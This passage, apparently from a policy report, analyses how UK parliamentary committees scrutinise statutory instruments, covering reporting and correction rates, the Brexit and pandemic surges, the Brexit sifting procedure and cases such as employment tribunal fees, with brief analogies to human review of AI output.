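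Records of people approving AI output can mislead in the same way. The log of final decisions will contain hardly any refusals if a reviewer gets the system's mistakes fixed while the work is in progress, or if the reviewer approves everything unread. An auditor would need the earlier versions and the reviewer's comments on them to tell these cases apart.

### Why a reporting rate is not a catch rate

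The committee's catch rate cannot be calculated from its return, because the return does not give the total number of defective instruments. Suppose that all of the 120 instruments were genuinely defective. If 150 of the 1,324 instruments were defective, the committee caught 80% of them, but if 600 were defective, it caught 20%.

The rate also depends on what the committee does with the defects it finds:

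reported share = prevalence × catch rate × share of caught defects that lead to a report.

For example, if 15% of instruments are defective and a committee catches 80% of those and reports 75% of the ones it catches, it reports 9% of all instruments. A weaker committee reading worse instruments would also report 9% if 40% were defective and it caught only 30% of those, again reporting 75% of the ones it caught. If counsel settled more problems by letter, the reported share would fall even though neither the drafting nor the reading had changed.

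Parliament's online procedure database keeps a running list for each outcome of the committee's work. UK Parliament's *Drawn to the special attention of the Houses* has 737 entries, and *Not drawn to the special attention of the Houses* has 5,085. Their closing dates are a few months apart, but together they imply a long-run reporting rate of about 13%, somewhat higher than the 10% for 2024–26. The fall is difficult to interpret because better drafting, less careful reading or a different mix of instruments could each produce it.

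The same caution applies to comparisons between departments. The Treasury's 3% may reflect clean drafting, or faults in financial regulations may be harder for a general lawyer to see. Some defects do get past the committee, since Hansard Society researchers told MPs in 2014 about an order that officials had needed to amend three or four times.

### What the Lords committee passes and flags

The Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee, which looks at policy, makes no comment on some instruments, writes a short information paragraph about others, and draws the most important or troubling to the special attention of the House. An information paragraph means the committee had no concerns but thought the instrument substantial enough for members to know about.

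By September 2025, UK Parliament's *Considered by the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee* listed 6,139 instruments. The database's *No comment* list had 3,625 entries, about 59%, and its *Information paragraph* list had 1,892, about 31%. The remaining tenth or so would include the instruments that the committee drew to special attention. The Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *13th Report of Session 2026–27* (2026) drew three instruments to special attention and included information paragraphs on ten more, on subjects from tenancy deposits to sanctions on Iran.

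Both committees therefore single out about one instrument in ten, although they look for different things. This may be a coincidence, or a tenth may be about as much as busy members will read. If the latter, the rate partly reflects how much attention members have rather than the quality of the instruments.

The middle level, the information paragraph, is relevant to human review of AI output. A reviewer who can only approve or object has no good way to report that an item is sound but important. The information paragraph lets a committee do so with little effort, and members who know the subject can then take a second look.

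### What the government did with the findings

The Joint Committee first published figures of this kind in October 2025, in a report covering the previous twelve months. It encouraged departments to reflect on the findings and consider how to avoid having instruments reported in future. In its response that November, the government said it had asked departments to review their quality checks, with particular attention to reported instruments and recurring problems, and that officials would receive the results.

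When the committee published its return for the whole session in April 2026, it asked for a summary of what the reviews had found. The Leaders of the two Houses, the ministers responsible for government business there, replied in June, and the Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments published their letter on 3 July. In the letter's one sentence on the outcome of the reviews, the Leaders wrote that departments were "taking further steps to improve capability" through revised processes, updated training or more involvement by senior staff. They did not name a department that changed its checks, describe a fault that the reviews uncovered or set a target, but they accepted that some areas need further work "to reduce repeated errors".

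The committee's questions got departments to look at their own procedures, or at least to say that they had. The letter contains no evidence on whether the drafting improved.

The government had made a similar promise about explanatory documents three years earlier. According to Local Government Lawyer, a trade news site, the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee had been criticising their quality for two years when it reported in May 2023 on 700 instruments from the first year of a session. In response, the government agreed to set up a short-term steering group to find ways to change departments' culture. Problems with internal checks have continued at the Home Office, at least. In September 2026, the committee's *Twelfth Report* concluded from a recent error that the department's previous system for checking changes to the immigration rules had "significant flaws".

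### Where the debating time goes

People who doubt that Parliament's scrutiny is effective often point to the debates. At the 2014 hearing with the Hansard Society researchers, Charles Walker, then chair of the Commons Procedure Committee, said that Delegated Legislation Committees dealt with many instruments "in a matter of minutes", after a lot of time had been spent reaching that stage. Jenny Chapman, an opposition frontbencher, said that instruments in her area were rarely controversial but she felt obliged to turn up and make a speech.

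A short debate is acceptable if there is nothing to discuss. Simson Caird (2020), in *What is the aim of parliamentary scrutiny of delegated legislation?*, points out that Parliament never meant members to go through instruments line by line. After delegating the power, it leaves most of the scrutiny to specialist committees.

The way Parliament allocates its time is a stronger reason for concern. An affirmative draft gets a debate whether or not anybody wants one, while MPs who object to a negative instrument have to ask for time. Fowler (2023), in *Why MPs need our proposals to reform the delegated legislation system*, found that MPs tabled motions against 28 negative instruments between December 2019 and mid-March 2023. The Commons debated 11 of them, and the Leader of the Opposition had signed the motion in all but one of those cases.

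Some of those 11 debates took place only as the 2019–21 session was ending. *End of session SI debate spree highlights shortcomings of scrutiny process* (Fox and Fowler, 2021) reports that MPs debated negative instruments on three successive days, which improved the government's record at the last minute.

Vangimalla and West (2022), in *Living on a prayer (motion)*, concluded from the length of debates that members tend to give more meaningful scrutiny to instruments they want to debate than to those that procedure requires them to debate. They also found that peers want debates on negative instruments more than MPs do, and are better able to get them. The government does not control the timetable in the Lords.

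Debates occasionally catch a defect. MPs at the 2014 hearing recalled a colleague who had no vote on a Delegated Legislation Committee but attended to speak. He showed that an instrument's wording would not work because of how it separated rivers and fjords from the sea, and the minister withdrew it. A constituent had apparently alerted the MP, making this a fire alarm in McCubbins and Schwartz's sense. Jacob Rees-Mogg, who raised the case, called it very rare.

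### How often Parliament says no

In April 2016, Lord Judge, a former Lord Chief Justice, said in a lecture that one House or the other had rejected 17 of the 170,000 instruments made since 1950. Hodder Education Magazines' *The dangers of delegated legislation* reports the figure, which is one more than the Hansard Society had counted two years earlier. The Lords have made six of these rejections since 1968. None of these totals is exact. When a peer asked for official figures in 2002, the minister warned that officials had only recently begun to collect them systematically and that the list might be incomplete (Hansard, 2002). But even if the true number were twice as high, the rate would be only 1 in 5,000.

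Departments withdraw instruments far more often than Parliament rejects them. In the first six months of the 2023–24 session, they withdrew seven and laid six of those again, according to England. Those seven withdrawals equal over a third of the rejections Lord Judge counted over 66 years. Some withdrawals may have had nothing to do with scrutiny, but they show how much a count of lost votes can leave out.

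The Lords also have a reason to hold back. They might lose their veto by using it, so they cannot threaten departments very convincingly. The latest rejection in Lord Judge's count concerned tax credits, and it led the government to threaten the House's powers over instruments. Lord Strathclyde then reviewed those powers and considered removing the Lords from the process altogether, but decided against it. According to a speech in the Parallel Parliament transcripts, Labour in opposition did not support any motion to reject an instrument after that, even during Brexit.

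### Two explanations for the same record

Simson Caird argues that the two committees together form "a sophisticated and effective scrutiny system". He is struck by how few officials and lawyers supported them in the 2017–19 session, when departments laid 2,323 instruments. He says the committees give expert attention to instruments that would otherwise get none, and sometimes win concessions by raising technical and constitutional points. The government takes a similar view of correction slips, which the minister told peers were part of "a system that works very well".

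Others think the committees' review lacks force. Simson Caird himself grants that the committees can only draw Parliament's attention to a problem, and that it is often too late to shape the policy once a department has laid an instrument. Parallel Parliament records that in the debates on the 2025 bill, Lord Hunt of Wirral, who had just finished chairing the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee, said he was "very concerned indeed" about statutory instruments.

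Members would reject few instruments whether experts get faults corrected before a vote or the votes are a formality, so the rejection count cannot show which is the case. Simson Caird's figure of 2,323 instruments does not help much, because it measures coverage rather than the number of defects the committees found.

The optimistic explanation fits affirmative drafts fairly well, since counsel see them early. It fits negative instruments less well, because they are already law when the committee first sees them and MPs who object will probably not get a debate. For these instruments, review can prevent faults only if the prospect of a critical report makes departments more careful. The number of doubts about legal power, and the government's own mention of repeated errors, suggest that this incentive is not very strong.

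### Figures that would separate them

The committee could start by publishing how many drafts its counsel read before laying, how many they queried and how many the department then changed. If counsel queried three drafts in ten and departments amended nearly all of those, that would be good evidence that early review removes faults. If counsel queried only one in a hundred, either the drafts were clean for some other reason or counsel were missing faults. Counsel put their points to departments in writing, so the count should not take much extra work.

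For negative instruments, the most useful figures would be the share of reported defects that departments correct and how long they take to do it. If departments fix nearly all of them within weeks, a report has practical force even without a vote, but it has little if many defects remain uncorrected for a year. The committee could also compare its reports on each department's instruments, by ground, from one session to the next, to see whether departments stop making a mistake after the committee has objected to it. Small departments would have to be tracked for longer, because the Ministry of Defence, with 22 instruments in a session, could go from eight reports to five by chance.

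None of this would show what share of defective instruments the committee catches. To estimate that, someone would have to re-examine a random sample of the 1,186 instruments that the committee examined and did not report, preferably lawyers who had not worked on them. Finding defects in 2 out of 100 would suggest that the committee had missed about 24 defective instruments and caught over 80%, while finding them in 20 out of 100 would suggest that it had missed nearly 240 and caught about a third. A sample of 100 is too small for a precise estimate but large enough to distinguish between those two results. An easier alternative is to count the correcting instruments that departments later make, such as those from the Brexit and pandemic years, but this leaves out defects that nobody has noticed or corrected.

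## What happened when volume rose: Brexit and the pandemic

Twice between 2018 and 2021, UK departments produced far more instruments than usual, and the same committees had to check them. The first increase followed the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018, which kept existing EU law in force in the UK and gave ministers powers to repair the parts that would stop working after Brexit, such as references to EU agencies. The second came in 2020, when ministers used instruments to impose lockdowns, restrict travel and change benefits during the coronavirus pandemic.

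When the number of instruments rose during Brexit and the pandemic, departments also wrote them faster, the subject matter changed, and for part of the time the House of Lords gave its committee more members. These changes make it hard to isolate the effect of volume, but the committee published enough detail to separate some of the effects.

### How far the load rose

The House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *Interim report on the Work of the Committee in Session 2019–21* (2020) puts the committee's average load at 665 instruments a year from 2016 to 2019. The committee received 1,002 in the twelve months to mid-April 2019, at the height of preparations for Brexit, and 901 in the first year of the 2019–21 session.

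The average understates the jump because it includes the Brexit peak. Without those 1,002 instruments, the rest of the four years averages about 553 a year. Compared with that figure, the load rose by about 80% for Brexit and just over 60% for the first year of the pandemic session.

The instruments were also longer. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, counted 622 Brexit instruments among the 1,835 that departments laid in the 2017–19 session, and these averaged 18 pages, almost double the average for 2015–16. (Simson Caird's total for the session is 2,323, so the two counts must be based on different definitions of an instrument.) If Brexit instruments made up a third of the total in the peak year, as they did across the session, the committee had well over twice the usual number of pages to read that year.

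For Brexit, the Lords had time to prepare. The government had forecast 800 to 1,000 Brexit instruments, later cut to below 600. According to the House of Lords summary of its committees' work in 2018–19, the committee split its work between two sub-committees in October 2018 and brought in 11 extra members. The sub-committees met weekly until the end of April 2019 and dealt with about 19 items per meeting, about the same as the committee had in the five months before the split, although the monthly volume had roughly tripled.

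The pandemic, which nobody had planned for, came when the committee was again a single panel of 11 members, with a clerk, two advisers and an assistant. Over the session it dealt with about 25 items per meeting. The year's 901 instruments work out at nearly nine a week for each of the two advisers, compared with five or six for each of today's three advisers at the pace of early 2023–24. The pandemic is therefore a better test than Brexit of what happens when volume grows without an increase in reviewers.

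The government also tried to spread instruments more evenly over time by requiring departments to get approval from a Cabinet committee before laying one. This is a mild version of the cap that Naito proposes. The Lords committee thought the requirement had helped, but the last quarter of 2020 was still exceptionally busy because Brexit, pandemic and ordinary instruments arrived together.

### Corrections doubled

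The House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee regards a correction rate of 5% as tolerable. Its *Work of the Committee in Session 2019–21* (2021) reports that departments corrected 119 of the session's 1,227 instruments, or 9.7%, and replaced 70 explanatory memoranda. In the first year alone, departments made 86 corrections to instruments, compared with the 45 that a 5% rate would have produced.

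Many of the errors were elementary. Ministers signed the wrong document or did not sign at all, instruments lacked a start date, and lockdown rules left out pubs or a particular council. The House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee took these as signs that departments had too little time to check their work. In the last four months of the session, with instruments arriving at about the same pace, the correction rate was still 10.1%, although the committee had expected departments to have adapted their checks by then.

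So the surge affected the people writing instruments as well as those reviewing them. The capacity model assumed that 10% of items were defective at any volume, but here the share almost certainly rose with volume. This effect may apply less to AI. An AI system does not skip its last check because it is tired or late, although the company running it may cut testing to release it sooner.

Some of the increase may come from better detection. Millions of people had to follow the lockdown rules, so an error such as leaving out pubs was likely to be noticed quickly. Corrections also lag behind errors, so a correcting instrument made in one session may fix a mistake from the session before.

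The 2017–19 session shows the same pattern. The Public Law Project found that the share of instruments needing correction more than doubled, and that departments laid 97 instruments before exit day to fix mistakes in earlier ones. That is one repair for every 19 instruments in the session, or one for every six Brexit instruments if all 97 repaired those.

The same study found that MPs spent 11 minutes debating a 26-page instrument on financial services that made 36 changes to existing law, or about 18 seconds per change. Joe Tomlinson, who wrote the study with Alexandra Sinclair, said that Parliament had rubber-stamped thousands of pages. He also said that much of this law was highly technical and suited to a streamlined process, and that on the whole the system could be said to have coped well. These judgements are compatible, because replacing the name of an EU agency with that of a British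 one needs little debate, but someone has to read the whole instrument to know that it does nothing else.

### Why departments corrected affirmative instruments more often

In the 2019–21 session, departments corrected 59 of 405 affirmative instruments (14.6%) and 60 of 822 negative ones (7.3%). Chance alone would very rarely produce a gap this wide. The gap is surprising because counsel routinely check affirmative drafts before departments lay them.

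Affirmative instruments were probably harder to write. Under the 2018 Act, ministers had to use this procedure if, for example, a Brexit instrument created a criminal offence or gave a British authority the power to make rules that an EU body used to make. Some of these instruments were very long, including one of over 600 pages on product safety. If every page is equally likely to contain an error, doubling the length of an instrument with a 7.3% chance of needing correction raises that chance to about 14%. Length alone could therefore explain the whole gap if affirmative instruments were twice as long as negative ones. Haste may also have contributed, since 89 of the 405 were coronavirus rules that ministers signed before Parliament had voted.

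More people also read an affirmative instrument closely, because officials have to prepare a minister to defend it in two debates, and peers and MPs have to find something to say about it. In doing so, they may find an error that would go unnoticed in a negative instrument.

A department can easily replace a draft, but correcting a negative instrument already in force takes another instrument, so the department may leave a small fault uncorrected.

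Ease of replacement looks like a minor reason for the gap, because a gap also appears in explanatory memoranda, which departments can replace equally easily under either procedure. Departments replaced 7.9% of the memoranda for affirmative instruments and 4.6% of those for negative ones, though some of the affirmative memoranda may have changed only because the draft did. The remaining explanations are difficulty, haste and closer reading.

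If departments corrected affirmative instruments more often because those were harder to write, negative ones had fewer defects and there is nothing more to explain. But if both kinds were equally faulty and people read the affirmative ones more closely, about 120 of the 822 negative instruments needed correcting and departments corrected only half of them. Comparing the correction rates of affirmative and negative instruments of the same length would help decide between these explanations.

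### Law that took effect before anyone could check it

The pandemic removed most of the time normally available for review. The House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee tracked 327 instruments with "Coronavirus" in the title during the session. Of these, 180 (55%) came fully into force within 48 hours of laying, and another 16 came partly into force in that time.

The Hansard Society's *Coronavirus Statutory Instruments Dashboard, 2020-2022* (2020) uses a broader definition and covers a longer period. It counts 582 pandemic-related instruments up to March 2022. Departments broke the 21-day convention for 228 of the 417 negative instruments, and 66 instruments of all kinds took effect before Parliament had received them. Only 44 were drafts under the usual affirmative procedure, so for more than nine instruments in ten, any vote or published report came after the rule was law.

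Ministers changed or revoked many rules before reviewers could catch up. They amended the regulations on international travel more than 50 times before replacing them in May 2021, and amended the replacement within three days. The House of Lords debated several instruments that the government had already revoked. The committee still looked at every instrument, but a finding about a rule that no longer exists is of little use. Anyone overseeing an AI agent that revises its own work every few minutes will have the same difficulty.

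Keeping track of which rules were in force became a separate task. Some rules lapsed because nobody had noticed their expiry dates, and the committee began to publish a monthly list. It also decided to write an information paragraph on every pandemic instrument, however trivial, and these made up 309 of the session's 472 paragraphs. This helped members follow events, but a paragraph on a pandemic instrument no longer indicated that the instrument was worth reading.

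Departments saved time in ways that made review harder. According to the House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee, the health department used a standard memorandum for its coronavirus instruments, so several memoranda failed to explain why the particular change was necessary. One extended some "easements" to new areas without stating what the easements were. A generic explanation is worse for a busy reviewer than a short one because it takes time to read without answering the reviewer's questions.

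The emergency justified some of the speed, but the committee could not see why rules on selling Christmas trees or admitting foreign poultry workers had to take effect within 24 hours. The proportion of instruments in force within 48 hours fell from 58% in the first year to 35% in the last four months of the session. But Local Government Lawyer's *Peers raise concerns over Government curbing of parliamentary scrutiny* reports that the committee went on seeing instruments rushed into force without justification as the need for urgent action receded. In 2017 the committee had noticed an improvement in impact assessments, which set out the likely costs and benefits of a measure. It later found that the "exceptional volume" of instruments had undone this progress, according to Local Government Lawyer.

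### Why the reporting rates stayed flat

Corrections doubled, but the share of instruments that the committees reported hardly changed. The Lords committee reported 85 of its 1,227 instruments in 2019–21, or 6.9%, compared with its usual average of about 7%. The Joint Committee reported 104 of the 950 it examined between May 2018 and early April 2019, or 11%, compared with about 10% in the ordinary 2024–26 session.

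The Lords committee reported 17 instruments in the five months before the sub-committees started work, and the sub-committees reported 60 in the next six and a half. So reviewers did not have a fixed quota of attention in the simplest sense, which would mean reporting the same number in busy and quiet periods. Members could still have a proportional quota, singling out the most interesting 7% or so of whatever comes in. Figures from the House of Lords and the committee's report on the 2019–21 session allow a rough test of this. The items per meeting include proposals that the committee had to sift under the 2018 Act.

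| Period | Items per meeting | All instruments reported | Affirmative reported | Negative reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May to early October 2018, one committee | 19 | 17 of 243 (7%) | 12 of 48 (25%) | 5 of 195 (3%) |
| October 2018 to April 2019, two sub-committees | 19 | 60 of 741 (8%) | 44 of 344 (13%) | 16 of 397 (4%) |
| Session 2019–21, one committee | 25 | 85 of 1,227 (7%) | 30 of 405 (7%) | 55 of 822 (7%) |

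The overall reporting rate is steady, but the rates for affirmative and negative instruments changed. If the sub-committees had reported each type at the rate of the previous five months, they would have reported about 96 instruments instead of 60. A proportional quota would produce this shortfall, because the threshold for reporting rises when more instruments look important. The evidence is thin, however, because the first period had only 48 affirmative instruments. Their underlying reporting rate could have been as low as 14%, which would put the expected total close to the actual 60.

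A change in the instruments could also explain the table. The Lords committee judges policy, and it reported all but 8 of the 85 instruments in 2019–21 purely because their policy was interesting or important. The affirmative procedure is usually a fair sign of importance, but many Brexit instruments followed it because they met a legal test in the 2018 Act, even if they changed very little. The committee gave this explanation for its slightly low rate in the first year of the session, noting that at least 20% of the instruments merely adapted EU law. If we leave those out and assume that it reported none of them, it reported about 8% of the rest. Meanwhile, the government was using the negative procedure for more important matters than usual, such as permanent changes to planning law.

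This is probably the main explanation, because it accounts for both the fall in one column and the rise in the other. However, a proportional quota would explain why the two changes cancel out so neatly, and this explanation does not.

The Joint Committee's flat reporting rate is harder to explain, because checking technical instruments is its job. If the share of instruments with defects doubled, as the correction rate did, while the committee reported about the same share of all instruments, then the proportion of defective instruments that it caught, or chose to report, must have roughly halved.

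But the mix of procedures matters here too. Judging by the Lords figures, around 390 of the 950 instruments were affirmative. If the Joint Committee reported almost none of those, as in 2024–26, it reported about 19% of the others, compared with 13% in 2024–26. If so, the committee did find more faults in the instruments it first saw after laying, and its counsel's early check of drafts kept the total down. This assumes that counsel kept up the early check at the busiest time. In March 2019 the committee reviewed the government's responses to its findings and concluded that its work had had a substantial effect on the law. It still asked departments never to simply ignore a recommendation.

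### A sift for Brexit instruments

Parliament had expected the Brexit surge, and it added a new form of triage to the 2018 Act. The Act let ministers choose between the negative and affirmative procedures for many of the instruments made under it, and required a check on their choice. Blackwell (2018), in *EU (Withdrawal) Act SIs*, described how this would work.

A minister who wanted to use the negative procedure first published the text as a "proposed negative", with a memorandum. The Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee in the Lords and a new European Statutory Instruments Committee in the Commons then had ten sitting days to examine it. Either could recommend an upgrade to the affirmative procedure. If the minister agreed, the department withdrew the proposal and laid an affirmative draft. A minister who refused had to publish the reasons and could then go ahead under the negative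 procedure. Ministers could avoid the sift by declaring an instrument urgent.

If neither committee objected, the minister signed the instrument and laid it in the normal way. The House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee explains in *SLSC Sifting of proposed negatives* (2020) that the sift dealt with whether the procedure suited the content, and that routine policy scrutiny came afterwards. Passing the sift therefore did not mean that the text was sound, and the committee handled most of these texts twice. At the height of the Brexit work, proposals made up about a fifth of the items before the Lords sub-committees.

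The committees looked for importance rather than defects. The Lords committee asked whether the House would expect to debate the subject. The Northern Ireland Assembly's *Proposed Negative Statutory Instruments Recommended for Affirmative Procedure* gives the reasons for two early upgrades. One instrument removed a formal procedure for complaints about foreign trade barriers, and the Lords committee was not persuaded that the government had considered keeping a legal procedure alongside the informal one it planned. The other ended the duty to fly flags on government buildings in Northern Ireland on Europe Day. The Commons committee accepted that the change was not contentious, but wanted members to be able to check this for themselves because flags are so sensitive there.

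### What the sift picked out

The UK Parliament's procedure database has 57 entries under *European Statutory Instruments Committee (ESIC) recommended the instrument should follow the affirmative* and 279 under *European Statutory Instruments Committee (ESIC) agreed the instrument should follow the negative*. The Commons committee therefore recommended the affirmative procedure for 17% of the proposals it decided on before it closed in May 2024.

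The Lords committee recommended the affirmative procedure for 15% of the instruments it considered. UK Parliament's *Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee (SLSC) recommended the instrument should follow the affirmative* has 54 entries, and its *Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee (SLSC) agreed the instrument should follow the negative* had 303 by March 2026.

The two committees chose to upgrade similar shares of instruments, but often different ones. UK Parliament's *Proposed negative statutory instruments upgraded to affirmative All work packages* lists 81 instruments that at least one committee upgraded. The committees' separate totals add up to 111, so both upgraded only about 30 of the same instruments. A UK Parliament timeline records that they reached opposite conclusions about the same proposal on one day in November 2018.

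Both committees read the same proposals for the same purpose, which is rare and makes it possible to apply the two-checker estimate. The Lords committee picked about 30 of the 57 proposals that the Commons committee upgraded, or 53%. If it picked the same share of all the proposals that deserved an upgrade, about 103 deserved one, and the two committees together missed about 22 of them.

The estimate is too low if the committees influenced each other, and they deliberately worked closely together. A more basic objection is that whether the House would want to debate a proposal is a matter of opinion, so the committees may have disagreed because they had different interests, not because one of them overlooked something. Whatever the reason, either committee sifting alone would have let through at least 24 proposals that the other thought important enough for a debate.

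The Lords sifted most strictly during the busiest period. The Lords committee upgraded 2 of 19 proposals between May and early October 2018, and its sub-committees then upgraded 40 of 201. In the 2019–21 session, the committee upgraded 5 of 53. The upgrade rate roughly doubled at the peak, although a tired or overloaded sifter would be expected to let more proposals through. The extra members may have made stricter sifting possible, and the early Brexit proposals may have included more important changes.

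The sift also turned up clerical errors. In the first year of the 2019–21 session, the Lords committee received 32 proposals and upgraded only two. Departments had to lay six again because of significant mistakes. Typical faults over the session included a missing start date and different titles for the same instrument within one memorandum. Finding these errors was useful because sending back a flawed proposal takes less work than correcting a law, though nobody had designed the sift for this purpose.

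### What an upgrade was worth

Blackwell, then a researcher at the Hansard Society, predicted that the sift would add little. Ministers could ignore the committees' recommendations, because MPs had removed an amendment by Lord Lisvane, a former Clerk of the Commons, that would have made them binding. Even a successful upgrade would lead only to an ordinary debate in a Delegated Legislation Committee, where members have little information. In Blackwell's view, the Act had added "a toothless sift" to procedures that were already inadequate.

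The first worry proved unfounded: ministers accepted all five Lords recommendations in the 2019–21 session, and as of January 2026 UK Parliament's *Proposed negative statutory instrument Ministerial statement of disagreement with sifting recommendation* listed no refusals. Ministers also used this record to argue against stronger rules. In June 2023, a minister promised to respect the committees' judgement under a new Act and told peers that this made further safeguards unnecessary, according to Parallel Parliament's *Retained EU Law (Revocation and Reform) Bill Debate* (2023).

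But perfect compliance is weak evidence of power when complying is easy. An upgrade meant a delay of a few weeks and two debates that the government could expect to win, so it had no reason to start a public argument over one.

Even so, an upgrade had some value. It guaranteed a debate, whereas in the 2016–17 session MPs objected to 23 negative instruments and got time to debate only 10. It also gave MPs a committee report to draw on in the debate, which they did not have for other affirmative instruments. Blackwell acknowledged that this evidence could be useful, but complained that it would exist for only some instruments.

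Some evidence suggests that the sift also changed the law itself. Sinclair and Tomlinson, in *Brexit Delegated Legislation*, describe a set of regulations on mad cow disease that dropped a legal duty to train the staff who carry out checks. The Lords committee criticised the omission and recommended an upgrade in December 2018, and the government put the duty back.

In another case the instrument never became law. The government proposed regulations in the mistaken belief that the UK had to be in the EU to remain a member of the European University Institute, a research university in Florence. The Commons committee upgraded the regulations in February 2019. In early 2020 Sinclair confirmed, in reply to a reader's comment, that the government had still not laid the affirmative version. New regulations on the institute passed the sift as a negative instrument in October 2023.

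In the first case a critical report seems to have been enough, and in the second the department had to start again and did not. Neither improvement came from the debate that an upgrade was supposed to provide. Blackwell was probably right about the debates, but underestimated what two committees could achieve by reading a proposal before it became law and publishing their opinion of it. Comparing each proposal with the draft that replaced it would show how often this happened, which two cases out of 81 cannot.

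### The sift since 2023

The Retained EU Law (Revocation and Reform) Act 2023 gave ministers powers to revoke or rewrite laws that the UK had kept after Brexit, and it reused the sift. The Lords committee applied the same criteria as before. In the Commons, the special sifting committee ended with the 2024 general election. By March 2026, subject committees were sifting proposals instead, including the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee and the Business and Trade Committee. Their members should know more about the subject of each proposal, but dividing the work among so many committees may make it harder to apply one standard.

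The committees had few proposals to consider. The Lords committee passed 19 proposals between July 2024 and March 2026, and the latest upgrade in UK Parliament's *Statutory instrument should be laid under the affirmative procedure Business items* dates from October 2023. Perhaps departments had learned which proposals the committees would object to and chose the affirmative procedure for them from the start. The remaining instruments may also have been less important, or the committees less demanding. The number of upgrades doesn't show which of these explanations apply.

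A deadline then produced one more small surge. In an April 2026 debate reported in Westminster Brief's *Draft Chemicals (Health and Safety) (Amendment, Consequential and Transitional Provision) Regulations 2026*, the government said it had to act because the 2023 Act's powers would expire in June. UK Parliament's *Proposed negative statutory instrument created Business items* shows 14 proposals in the first four months of 2026, after two in the previous nine months. The Lords committee had passed 11 of the 14 by 10 March.

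The sift remains in the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's terms of reference, but ministers now have much less power to make the instruments it was designed for. Solicitors Journal's *The quiet expiry of Brexit’s delegated powers* counts 6,925 laws inherited from the EU, 4,351 of them unchanged. Reforming them will now often take an Act of Parliament, which members can amend line by line.

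## Defects that scrutiny missed, and defects it found to no effect

A count of corrections gives a missing start date the same weight as an unlawful charge. Individual cases can show the step at which a fault got through, and whether reviewers overlooked it or saw it and could not stop it. This difference matters because extra reading time helps only with faults that reviewers overlook.

### Fees for employment tribunals

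Until July 2013, workers could take an employer to an employment tribunal for free. The Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for the courts, then introduced fees by order. A person claiming alone had to pay £390 for a simple claim, such as one for unpaid wages, and £1,200 for most others, including claims of unfair dismissal and discrimination. People with low incomes and few savings could apply for a reduction.

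Few instruments get as much debate as this one did. The Justice Gap's *Challenging fees* (2013) describes 16 MPs debating it for 90 minutes in a Delegated Legislation Committee, together with a companion order that extended the minister's fee-charging power to these tribunals. They approved both by nine votes to seven, and two days later the full House agreed by 272 to 209. The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments had considered the companion order before the Lords debated both orders on 8 July.

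Opponents predicted what would happen. In the Commons committee, Andy Slaughter of Labour said that nobody owed £200 in holiday pay would risk £390 to get it. In the Lords debate, recorded in Hansard's *Added Tribunals (Employment Tribunals and Employment Appeal Tribunal) Order 2013* (2013), Lord Beecham gave the example of seven supermarket workers who would have to pay £780 to recover £313.90 between them. He also read out a warning from employment judges in Scotland, who had told the government's consultation that unfair employers might routinely withhold small sums once claiming them cost too much. Lord McNally, the minister, had already addressed such concerns, saying that the fees were not meant to deter claims and that, with reductions for poorer claimants, the government did not believe they would.

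Before the fees began, the trade union UNISON applied for judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body has acted lawfully. It lost in two sets of High Court proceedings and in the Court of Appeal, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Union wins Supreme Court battle over imposition of fees in employment tribunals*. It then won unanimously in the Supreme Court on 26 July 2017, three days before the order's fourth anniversary.

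According to the UK Supreme Court's own summary of *R (on the application of UNISON) (Appellant) v Lord Chancellor (Respondent)* (2017), a fees order is unlawful if it creates a real risk of effectively preventing people from going to court. Households must be able to afford the fees without giving up an acceptable standard of living. Even affordable fees can be unlawful if no sensible person would pay them for the sum at stake. The judges found that this order was unlawful from the day the minister made it, and they quashed it. They also found that the higher fee discriminated indirectly against women, who brought a larger share of the claims that carried it.

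By then there was plenty of evidence of the fees' effect. In 2016 the Commons Justice Committee reported that cases brought by individuals had fallen by about 67%, to around 4,500 a quarter, or roughly 9,000 fewer each quarter (WiredGov's *Access to justice damaged by courts and tribunals fees changes*). Some of the lost claims may have been weak, and compulsory conciliation, which the government had planned for 2014, may have settled others. But claims for small sums fell the most, as one would expect if the fees were putting people off, and people who had not claimed mentioned fees more often than any other reason.

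More careful reading would probably not have settled the matter in 2013. The parent Act allowed the minister to charge fees, and a lawyer checking the draft could see the amounts, but whether those amounts went beyond the power depended on how people on low wages would react. Opponents in Parliament forecast this well, but the minister had a different forecast and the government had enough votes to pass the draft. The Supreme Court later relied on figures that could not exist until tribunals had been charging for some time. An AI system that drafts letters to benefit claimants could cause harm in the same way if each letter is accurate but together they discourage people from appealing. A reviewer who reads letters one at a time would be unlikely to notice, but a count of appeals might show it within months.

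Sir Stephen Laws, who headed the office that drafts government bills from 2006 to 2012, thought the court was wrong. He argued that Parliament has formal and informal ways to supervise instruments and "in practice as much influence as it chooses", and that judges should not question how it uses that influence. This order supports his argument fairly well, because both Houses had debated the objection that later succeeded in court. But neither House could write a lower fee into the order, such as the £50 suggested by Citizens Advice or the figure of about £100 suggested by the employers' organisation CBI.

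### Rules for children in care

The Adoption and Children (Coronavirus) (Amendment) Regulations 2020 relaxed ten sets of rules that protect children in care and those awaiting adoption. Social workers could visit some children by video call, and had to visit them only as soon as was "reasonably practicable". Panels that assess new foster carers became optional. The Department for Education laid the regulations on 23 April 2020 under the negative procedure, and they took effect the next day.

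Both committees objected within four weeks. In its *13th Report of Session 2019–21* (2020), published 13 days after the rules took effect, the House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee noted that the explanatory memorandum did not mention one of the larger changes, which let emergency placements last 24 weeks instead of six days. When the committee asked why the department had not consulted the Children's Commissioner, who promotes and protects children's rights in England, the department answered that the changes were "minor in nature". The committee doubted this and suggested that peers press the minister. UK Parliament's *Adoption and Children (Coronavirus) (Amendment) Regulations 2020 Work package* (2020) records that on 20 May the Joint Committee reported the same regulations for defective drafting and for needing explanation.

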